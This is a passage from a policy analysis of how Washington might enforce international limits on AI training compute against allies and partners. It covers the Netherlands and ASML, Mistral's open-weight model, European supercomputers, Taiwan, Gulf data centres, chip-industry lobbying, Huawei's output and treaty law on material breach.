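If an ally later adopts matching rules, Washington can lift its own. It must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally is granting licences too leniently. The commerce secretary can extend the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, but cannot exempt an ally permanently.

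The bill makes the penalty automatic unless officials certify good behaviour, as the Pressler amendment did for aid to Pakistan. It is stricter than most of the nuclear sanctions laws because it has no general waiver. But an administration that wanted to spare the Dutch could still certify that weaker Dutch controls had "the same practical effect" as American ones, which would be much more plausible than what Reagan certified about Pakistan. It could also keep the list of equipment short.

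The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 per cent and Techzine at 33 per cent, perhaps because only one counts income from servicing machines. China's share of system sales fell from 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026)).

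The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby Congress and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). In November he told the Dutch parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", a remark that People's Daily Online quoted with evident approval in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

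CSIS argues that Dutch and Japanese law does not let either government restrict exports of goods not covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among about 40 exporting countries. That seems too strong, since both governments managed to do so in 2023. Its political argument is more convincing. President Trump has imposed tariffs on Europe and repeatedly threatened to invade a NATO ally, so few Dutch politicians would gain by passing a law at his request. BIS has also lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier deals.

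An ally that goes along with Washington may also face retaliation from China. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. CSIS attributes this partly to pressure from a planned American rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Washington later delayed the rule. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut Honda factories in Mexico.

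Supporters of the MATCH Act hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the act is too broad as written and may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

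The Dutch object more to Washington deciding for them than to working with it. Tom's Hardware reported that they joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, during the dispute. If the Netherlands had itself signed an AI limit, it could no longer complain that Congress was imposing foreign rules. Washington would be asking it to honor its own commitment, which is easier to defend.

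A production limit would be much harder to defend on economic grounds. The MATCH Act threatens ASML's Chinese sales, while a cap on advanced chips would also threaten its sales to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. American business would also turn from supporting enforcement to opposing it. The current controls appeal to American toolmakers, who have lost Chinese customers and want foreign competitors to lose them too. The committee text even forbids extending the deadline if that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under a cap on AI chips, Nvidia and its customers would lobby for the allies to produce more.

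### Mistral as a test

Controls on chipmaking machines show how the United States treats allies that supply China. A French company's latest model is a better test of whether the United States would stop an ally from developing AI for itself.

Mistral, based in Paris, released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. After about three weeks of further training and outside testing, Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

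If each processor does 2.3 times the work of an H100, and the cluster ran at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, two months of training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure could be half that, since models of this type often use chips less efficiently. Both figures are at least ten times the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban and well under 10^26. The three weeks of extra training could also have exceeded MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. At the same efficiency, a tenth of the cluster would have passed that limit in about three days.

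Suppose a treaty with MIRI's limits had been in force, and France had joined it. Washington's options would have narrowed quickly:

| Stage | What Washington could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Refuse to license the chips | France needs no licence for them under current rules, and 4,000 chips is a small order |
| The first three days | Ask Paris to halt the run before it passes 10^24 FLOP | Officials would have to know about it almost at once |
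| The rest of the two months | Threaten French access to future chips | Mistral could finish with the chips it had |
| Preview, 6–29 October | Press Paris to block publication, and name the breach in public | The weights already exist, and an employee could leak them |
| After publication | Order American websites to remove the files, and punish Mistral | Anyone may already have a copy |

The preview would have been Washington's best opportunity. Mistral had announced the model's size and its plan to release the weights, and it was testing the model with government authorities, so Washington would not have needed spies to find out. It would have had 23 days to persuade Paris. Washington needed about five months after the first direct request to persuade South Korea, even though South Korea was far more dependent on the United States.

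Once the weights were public, enforcement could only punish the company or prevent the next model. At eight bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte and fit on one ordinary hard disk. Sixteen H100 chips together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a buyer could run Large 4 on a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but someone with the weights can retrain it to refuse fewer.

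Denying Mistral new chips would be the most useful penalty. The company uses American-designed processors and will need many more to keep up with its competitors. BIS could write a licence requirement for Mistral alone, or add Mistral to the blacklist it uses for Chinese companies. Treasury sanctions would go further, by frightening off banks and customers. They would also affect the Dutch company ASML, which bought about 11 per cent of Mistral in 2025. Washington could end up penalising ASML's investment while asking ASML to help limit the supply of machines.

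France would probably resist. It has its own nuclear weapons and needs American protection less than Germany or South Korea does. It would also be defending a company that describes its models as a foundation for "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that customers can run without relying on a foreign company. A 2023 law allows the EU to answer economic coercion with tariffs and restrictions on foreign companies, and member governments would come under pressure to use it.

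American officials might also decide that Large 4 was not worth the quarrel. In 78 per cent of the blind coding comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to those of Large 4. A model that is over the limit but weaker than existing American ones would be easy to excuse, but other allies would then conclude that the 10^24 threshold did not mean much.

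European regulators may be better placed to act. The EU's AI Act already presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The Commission can fine developers and, in serious cases, order a model off the European market, but it cannot ban a training run because of its size alone. If European governments gave it that power under a treaty, Washington's role would be to complain to the Commission when it failed to act, which would be less humiliating for France than American sanctions.

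### Europe's public computing sites

Governments own some of Europe's largest clusters. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors roughly equivalent to H100s. A training run using the whole machine at 40 per cent efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 hours. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one site could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 10^26 in a month.

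CSIS reported in the spring that the Commission was preparing plans to triple the EU's data centre capacity within seven years. The plans are partly meant to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies. If they work, Washington will have fewer ways to interrupt European training runs, though the new sites will still need American-designed chips for some time.

Public ownership of supercomputers makes cheating harder to hide. Universities apply for time on machines like JUPITER, legislatures approve the funding, and operators record who ran which jobs. Officials could probably monitor such a site more easily than a private cluster in Abu Dhabi. But if they found a breach, they would be accusing a government rather than a company. The United States could hardly blacklist a German national laboratory without starting a dispute with Germany, where it bases tens of thousands of troops.

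Germany still depends on American troops, as in the 1960s, but threatening to withdraw them is now less effective. Trump has questioned American commitments to NATO so often that European governments are already spending heavily to prepare for a smaller American presence. By Gerzhoy's reasoning, these governments would have little reason to give up an AI programme for protection they expected to lose anyway.

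South Korea might be easier to pressure. It has a large AI programme, and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply its government and companies with more than 260,000 processors. It also relies on American troops and the American nuclear guarantee for protection against a nuclear-armed North Korea. But Washington would have to be careful, because SK Hynix and Samsung could hurt American AI companies by delivering memory chips late.

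### Taiwan

Taiwan depends on the United States more than any other chip producer does. It needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion and has no realistic alternative supplier. The same dependence helped Washington shut down Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1988. But Taiwan now makes chips that the American economy cannot do without, which it did not do then.

The harshest American threats against Taiwan would be hard to believe. If Washington withheld arms to punish Taiwan for breaking an AI limit, it would raise the risk of a war over the factories that supply American AI companies. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce what the United States would lose in such a war, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to defend them. They would want a firm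 American promise of defense before accepting a production limit that weakened that reason.

Washington has an easier route through TSMC. In late 2024, after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a processor from the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. TSMC complied without Washington having to negotiate a treaty or threaten to weaken Taiwan's defence. American officials could use the same kind of order to make TSMC report every AI chip it produces or supply only registered buyers. They could also limit the chips that Nvidia and other American designers order from TSMC, which would cut its AI production without regulating Taiwan.

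Taiwan would also be hard to include in a treaty, because most countries do not recognise it as a state. It lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971, and only about a dozen governments now have full diplomatic relations with it. China, which claims the island, would probably refuse to sign an AI agreement that listed Taiwan as an equal member. If Beijing signed on Taiwan's behalf, Taipei would reject the arrangement and China could not carry it out there.

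Taiwan has accepted international obligations before without a ruling on whether it is a state. It ratified the NPT in 1970, and after it lost its place in international organisations, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept inspecting its reactors under an agreement that also included the United States. Taiwan later joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement, with Taiwan's commitments in a separate document and the United States as the third party. Taiwan would want to exclude Chinese inspectors from TSMC's factories, because the inspectors could steal its methods or help Chinese forces choose targets. Beijing would have to rely on other countries' inspectors at the world's most important chip factories. If those inspectors reported missing chips or a forbidden training run, China would complain to Washington,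 and an American president would have to decide whether to punish Taiwan at the request of the government that threatens to invade it.

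## Why would policing allied computing mean policing American companies?

Taiwan and the Netherlands have some protection from American pressure because American companies cannot do without their factories. The Gulf states have a different kind of protection because American companies design the chips in Gulf data centres, run some of the largest sites and rent much of the capacity. If Washington limited computing there, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI would be among the first companies to lose money.

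### Who builds and runs the Gulf data centres

Stargate UAE, the first large part of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a 1-gigawatt site that will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its developer is Khazna, a G42 company (Varghese, *New update on Stargate UAE*). G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre (IEEE ComSoc, *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*). Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

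Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The UAE Embassy had expected 500 megawatts this year, but 200 megawatts could still support about 100,000 B200 chips, equivalent to 230,000 H100s, at the ratio Lennart Heim used for the whole campus. At 40 per cent efficiency, these chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in three hours and 10^26 in under two weeks.

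Emirati money also pays for AI in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first backers of Stargate's American sites, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists further Emirati investment there as half of the deal. By November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a role in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI had also just signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government and with energy companies (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The Abu Dhabi government, whose computing Washington might want to limit, is therefore OpenAI's customer and has close ties to OpenAI's landlord, G42, and to one of its investors, MGX.

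In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Aramco, the state oil company, holds 49 per cent of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain's projects have a wider mix of customers.

| Project | Planned size | Who builds it | Who runs or rents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | G42, through Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle operate it |
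| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | Humain | An unnamed American customer takes 50 megawatts |
| Oxagon campus, Neom | 1.5 gigawatts, with the first 100 megawatts under construction | Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi developer | Nebius is the first customer |
| xAI project, announced in 2025 | 500 megawatts | Humain and xAI | xAI |
| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | $5.3 billion | Amazon | Amazon, which rents it to customers |

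Work at Oxagon had begun by September (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)), and Nebius signed up in October (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Nebius is based in Amsterdam, so Washington could not give it orders as easily as it could Oracle. But Nebius lists its shares in New York, uses Nvidia chips and has a contract worth more than $17 billion to supply Microsoft, so it would be unlikely to defy the Commerce Department for long.

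The Saudi sites probably need American tenants more than American AI developers need Saudi sites. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) notes that the leading American developers have already committed most of their training to large suppliers through 2027, and it doubts that Saudi data centres can rent out as much capacity as they plan to build. In *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, Hancock (2026) also thinks finding customers could be difficult.

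Humain has nevertheless borrowed as if it will have the customers. In November it signed state loans of up to $293 million for chips using about 25 megawatts and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve a gigawatt. If Washington stopped the chip shipments, Humain would have a grid connection able to power forty times the computing the first loan pays for.

### How much of the world's AI computing is American?

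*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad (Epoch AI).

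OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use, so an order to a few cloud companies could also reach most of the leading American developers, wherever they train.

In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They add that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI, whose data they use, put about 15 per cent of the total in China. That left roughly a tenth for all other countries combined, including the sites American companies own there.

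These figures come from different dates and datasets, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much computing American companies own abroad. But in 2025 they clearly owned little in allied and partner countries compared with what they owned at home. That amount is growing, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) shows how concentrated the new construction is. By July 2026 just over 60 very large sites, some of them unfinished and three of them in China, accounted for the equivalent of about 12 million H100s.

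Washington could therefore forbid the largest training runs in every partner country without taking away much of what American companies already have. The ban would mainly limit growth they have planned and promised to investors. Companies tend to fight hard over that too, but a president could at least tell them truthfully that most of their business was safe.

### From a limit to a lost sale

Suppose an AI agreement is in force, the UAE has refused to let inspectors into Stargate UAE, and Washington decides to stop the site from adding its next 200 megawatts. The order would pass from company to company roughly as follows.

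1. BIS restores the licence requirement for the UAE. It has to do this first because OpenAI, Oracle and G42 can currently receive chips there without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it act without asking for public comment.
2. Nvidia, or the company that assembles its chips into servers, applies for a licence and BIS refuses.
3. Nvidia loses the sale. At about $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for a B300, 100,000 chips would bring in $4 billion.
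4. The buildings stand empty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost. If Stargate UAE costs $30 billion per gigawatt, G42 would have spent around $1.2 billion on buildings, power and cooling with nothing to put in them.
5. OpenAI and Oracle have less computing to use or rent out. The Carnegie paper assumes a price of $10 an hour for a GB200, a unit containing two B200s, and that customers use the machines 70 per cent of the time. On those assumptions the site would forgo about $3 billion in revenue a year.
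6. Customers who had reserved the capacity demand it or their money back. Contracts usually excuse a company that the law forbids to deliver, so the lawyers would mostly argue about who bears the loss.

The revenue figure overstates the damage from a short dispute, because a delay postpones both income and some costs. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or a little over 5 per cent of its value. A site twice as large might lose about $1 billion.

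Nvidia might lose very little, at least while its chips are scarce, because it could sell the same processors to a waiting customer in Texas a few weeks later. A building outside Abu Dhabi can't be moved, so the heaviest losses would fall on G42 and the companies that had planned to use the site. Nvidia could lose more if the agreement restricts large clusters everywhere, because there might then be no other customer for such a big order.

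The UAE could also retaliate in the United States by delaying its promised investment in American data centres or staying out of OpenAI's next financing round. South Korea had nothing comparable to withhold in 1975, when Kissinger's officials threatened to refuse it a loan. A president who threatened the UAE would risk losing planned Emirati investment in American companies.

The war with Iran has made the Gulf a less attractive place for that money. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that if a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised insurance costs, a data centre in the UAE would go from slightly more valuable than an American one to about 8 per cent less valuable. American companies might then care less about losing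 their Gulf sites.

But the same attacks could make the sites harder to police. People familiar with the plans told Reuters, in a report that The Straits Times republished, that Emirati officials will probably spread the later phases across the country. The officials are also considering building some of the sites underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said only that it continuously reviews the plans. An inspector could watch one large campus fairly easily, but would need far more access to be sure what was running at a dozen fortified sites.

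### Why an order to Oracle is easier than a threat to Abu Dhabi

Because American companies are involved, Washington also has a legal advantage it lacked in most of the nuclear cases. It had no authority over Dimona or Kahuta and could only threaten the governments that ran them. But Oracle and Nvidia have to obey American law, and anyone who deliberately breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

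Under its January 2026 policy, BIS already requires a company seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 in China to describe the buyer's security measures and name any remote users based in, or owned from, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment (BIS). Officials could similarly ask a company selling to the UAE to declare the training runs it expects its customers to carry out. They would get better information from Oracle's billing records than American scientists got from guided tours of Dimona.

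The president can go further in an emergency. The law behind most American sanctions lets him forbid American companies from dealing with a named foreign project. If he named Stargate UAE, Oracle would have to stop operating it, even if every chip had arrived legally.

His authority is weaker inside the building. A G42 company is the developer, the country's police are Emirati, and many of the staff would be subject to Emirati law. The UAE could order those staff to keep the machines running after Oracle's managers had left. A large cluster is difficult to run without its usual operator, but a training run might need only another week to finish.

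Washington would gain more control if G42 became an American company, as the licence rules encourage it to do by April 2027. A Saudi or Emirati company that trained its own model in its own buildings would still be much harder to control. American ownership is therefore most useful for enforcing limits at the sites where American companies have the most to lose.

The involvement of American companies can hinder enforcement as well as help it. A company that must obey a US order also has American lawyers, employees in many congressional districts and executives who can call the White House. Washington would find it legally easier to stop Oracle than to stop the UAE, but it might find it politically harder, since Oracle would argue on the UAE's side.

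### The campaign against the Diffusion Rule

In early 2025, Oracle executive Ken Glueck attacked the AI Diffusion Rule before the Biden administration had published it. He predicted that it would shrink the market open to American companies by about 80 per cent and hand it to China. Oracle had a particular reason to object, because three months earlier it had announced more than $6.5 billion of cloud investment in Malaysia, which the rule placed in its middle tier of countries.

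Nvidia objected on the day of the announcement, a week before Trump returned to office. It called the rule a secretive overreach that would damage American leadership, and it praised the approach of the first Trump administration. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, first said that the company could comply. In February he asked Trump's officials to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the limits on how many chips countries like Poland and the UAE could buy.

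Industry had nearly four months to lobby a new administration before most of the rule applied. BIS abandoned the rule two days before the compliance deadline, saying that it would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class.

Lobbying was probably only part of the reason officials dropped the rule. The middle-tier governments were protesting too, and Trump was about to announce the Abu Dhabi campus, which would have been hard to reconcile with a cap. It is hard to say how much the companies' arguments influenced the decision, but officials had good reason to think nobody powerful would defend the rule once they dropped it.

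The companies did not need to spend much on this lobbying. Nvidia reported only $640,000 of federal lobbying in 2024, though it spent several times as much in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying in 2024, but most of the issues it lobbied on had nothing to do with chips. American disclosure forms give quarterly totals that aren't broken down by subject, so the public cannot tell how much any company spent fighting export controls. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, could also meet the president in person, which probably mattered more than the company's lobbying budget.

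### Would Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

Oracle, Nvidia and Microsoft all warned that countries unable to buy American chips would buy Chinese ones. Washington would then lose the sale and its influence over the buyer without preventing any training. The argument has had some effect. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let China buy the H200, and McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, attributes the decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia.

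Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does not make nearly enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million this year, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the high end of the estimate.

The UAE alone could use more computing than Huawei's whole output for 2026 would provide. If the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's draft terms of 2025 were B200s, they would be equivalent to 1.15 million H100s, about 30 per cent more than that output. Huawei also has to serve Chinese companies first, and they are short of computing.

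The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories have only begun to make in quantity. Huawei has been using up South Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and it has fitted half of this year's chips with slower memory. Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

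McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, reached a similar result a year earlier by a simpler method. He multiplied the chip performance in each company's published plans by estimates of how many chips it could make. He found that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and his median estimate was under 3 per cent. The rough agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but American officials have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000.

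Chinese computing is also expensive to build. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and cost some $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has about as much computing power as Washington approved for G42 in a single decision in November 2025, and 7 per cent as much as the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee (Cottier, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). If the estimates for Stargate UAE are right, G42 and its partners will get nearly three times as much for roughly the same money, and more than twice as much per megawatt.

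China has not built much abroad either. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

The warning about China is therefore wrong if it means that Huawei could replace Nvidia across the Gulf, Europe and South-East Asia in the next few years. But even a small share of Huawei's chips could undermine a strict limit on training. One per cent of its 2026 output, about 8,800 H100-equivalents, could reach MIRI's 10^24 threshold in a little over three days at 40 per cent efficiency, though Huawei's less mature software might stretch that to a week. The same chips would need about eleven months to reach 10^26, so Chinese supply would threaten a higher limit much less.

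Huawei's chips are also more competitive for running models than for training them. Running a model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. If Epoch AI is right in its guess that Huawei's best new chip costs $20,000, that chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar. A partner that lost access to Nvidia's chips could use Huawei's to serve an existing model to its population, but it would find training a leading model much harder.

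Washington could make the warning come true by selling China more chips. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could use the H200s at home and export Huawei's chips. The January 2026 policy limits shipments, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The companies' warning applies best to limits the United States imposes alone, as it did in 2025. If China had signed an agreement, Beijing would be breaking its own promise by helping a Gulf government build a forbidden cluster, and Washington could respond by leaving the agreement. Under a joint limit, Washington would have to worry more about smugglers and covert Chinese sales than about losing a whole market.

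### When companies want controls

American companies often disagree about chip controls. Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025. It asked the administration to lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could import without a licence, and to spend more on catching smugglers. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales about smuggling. Anthropic sells AI models and rents the computers it uses, so it loses nothing directly when Nvidia sells fewer chips abroad, and it gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

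The GAIN AI Act split the industry in a similar way. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer scarce AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. Nvidia opposed it, while Amazon and Microsoft, which would have gained priority as buyers, supported it. In early December Huang met Trump and Republican senators and told reporters that the act would be worse for the country than the Diffusion Rule. Congress left the act out of the final bill.

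Part of the idea survived in the H200 policy that BIS issued the following month. Under that policy, an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer. Nvidia had kept the priority rule from becoming law but had to accept a version of it to return to the Chinese market.

Nvidia had a different worry about the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require advanced chips to have some way to confirm their location. Nvidia warned that built-in tracking and remote shut-off switches would give hackers a way in and make foreign customers distrust American hardware. It later developed location software that customers could choose to install. A compulsory version would be one of the most useful tools for enforcing an AI limit, because officials could check whether a partner had gathered more chips in one place than it had declared.

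The November 2026 rule is better evidence that Washington will act against a chipmaker's interests. It made Nvidia seek licences for five growing markets. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect without the usual public comment period, so industry had almost no time to organise, compared with four months to fight the Diffusion Rule.

Nvidia was also unusually weak that week, because Huang had resigned days earlier and journalists were asking about a reported $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed (Johnson). The large American cloud companies had less reason to complain, because the rule exempts American-owned buyers, which lets Amazon and Microsoft expand in the five countries more easily than their local competitors can.

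An order that emptied a building at Stargate UAE would have none of these advantages. It would hurt OpenAI and Oracle along with Nvidia, and officials could not justify it by citing a Chinese customer. The industry would probably unite against it, as most of it did in early 2025.

A limit that also bound the United States might divide the companies again. If OpenAI and Anthropic could not train larger models at home, they would not want Mistral or an Emirati institute to train them abroad. They might lobby for strict enforcement, as American toolmakers now lobby to restrict ASML. The cloud companies might join them to keep customers from moving to a country that ignored the rules.

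Nvidia would be the hardest to persuade, because a training limit would reduce its sales everywhere. But MIRI's draft would still allow large clusters in monitored buildings, where companies could run existing models for hospitals, banks and government offices. If negotiators guaranteed chipmakers that market in the Gulf as well as in Texas, Nvidia would have something to lose if a partner's cheating ended the agreement.

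## Would exemptions for US allies give China grounds to break an agreement?

If the United States signed an AI limit with China but exempted an ally or partner, either in the text or by ignoring its violations, the exemption might harm China, give it a legal right to stop complying, or lead it to actually stop. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, an exemption could harm China badly without giving it a legal right to stop complying, and China could leave over an exemption that hardly harmed it.

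### How much an exempt partner would add

Exempting a partner could give the United States a higher effective limit than China. For example, if the agreement capped each side at one million H100-equivalents and an exempt partner rented another 500,000 to American labs, American developers could use 1.5 million, or 1.5 times China's limit.

More generally, if the cap is C and the partner rents a share s of its P chips to American labs, the ratio is 1 + sP/C. A partner that rented out only half its chips would lower the ratio to 1.25, while three partners that rented out all of theirs would raise it to 2.5. Lennart Heim estimates that the finished Abu Dhabi campus could hold the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s. If the campus were exempt and American labs rented all of it, the ratio would be almost 7.

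At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a million H100s would perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, and 1.5 million would do it in 19. How long that advantage lasted would depend on the pace of research. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, Chinese developers could match the larger American run after about four and a half months. If the agreement slowed research so that the computation needed fell by only a third each year, they would need a year.

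What the partner does with its chips changes the answer:

| The partner's 500,000 chips | Chips American labs can use | Ratio to China's million |
|---|---|---|
| Open to American labs, no inspection | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Open and inspected, but outside the American cap | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Open and inspected, with rentals counted against the American cap | 1 million | 1 |
| Closed to American labs, no inspection | 1 million if everyone obeys, up to 1.5 million if not | 1 to 1.5 |
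| Closed to American labs and inspected | 1 million | 1 |

Inspection alone only lets China measure the gap. It helps protect China only if the rented chips count against the American cap or inspectors check that no American lab is using them. Even then, the partner could train its own model and give the weights to an American company. Full protection would require keeping both the partner's chips and its models from American labs.

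A rule that allowed the partner to run existing models but not train new ones could leave China worse off than the table suggests. Suppose the United States and China each have a million chips and use 600,000 to run models for customers and 400,000 for training. American labs could move 500,000 chips' worth of customer use to the partner's 500,000 chips and use the freed chips at home for training. They would then have 900,000 chips for training, 2.25 times China's 400,000, and inspectors in the partner country would find no training there.

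The argument so far assumes a cap on the number of chips. Under a ban on large training runs, such as the limit of 10^24 FLOP that MIRI proposes, extra chips give no advantage to anyone who obeys. But an exempt partner with 500,000 uninspected chips could pass that limit in about 83 minutes, and in a month could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit China had agreed to. Inspectors with the power to stop a run would remove most of that danger, but a partner that accepted them would give up most of its exemption.

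### When the law would let China stop complying

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on how states make treaties and get out of them. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the convention.

Under the convention, a state may suspend or end a treaty in response to a "material breach" by another party. A breach is material if that party repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A late report on a data centre would probably not qualify, but a secret training run far above the ceiling would.

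After such a breach of a treaty between two states, the injured state may end the whole agreement. In a treaty with many members, a single state usually has weaker remedies. A state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A state may suspend its obligations towards all members only if the breach radically changes the position of every member. Arms control is the usual example of this rule, because one member's rearmament can endanger all the others.

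A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If the UAE never joined an AI agreement, it would not break the agreement by training a large model. The United States would not automatically be in breach either, because a state is responsible for its own conduct, not its partners'. China would have to show that the United States had broken a commitment of its own. That commitment could resemble the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the five nuclear powers promised not to help other states build nuclear weapons.

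| What happens | Has the United States broken the agreement? | China's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The text exempts the partner | No, because China accepted the exemption | No breach to cite |
| The partner stays out and trains its own model | No | No breach to cite |
| The partner stays out and rents chips to American labs | Only if the cap covers American companies' computing abroad | Strong if it does, weak if it doesn't |
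| Washington sells chips to a non-member after promising not to | Yes, and probably materially | Strong |
| The partner joins and then cheats | Not by that fact alone | May suspend the treaty towards the partner, and possibly towards everyone |

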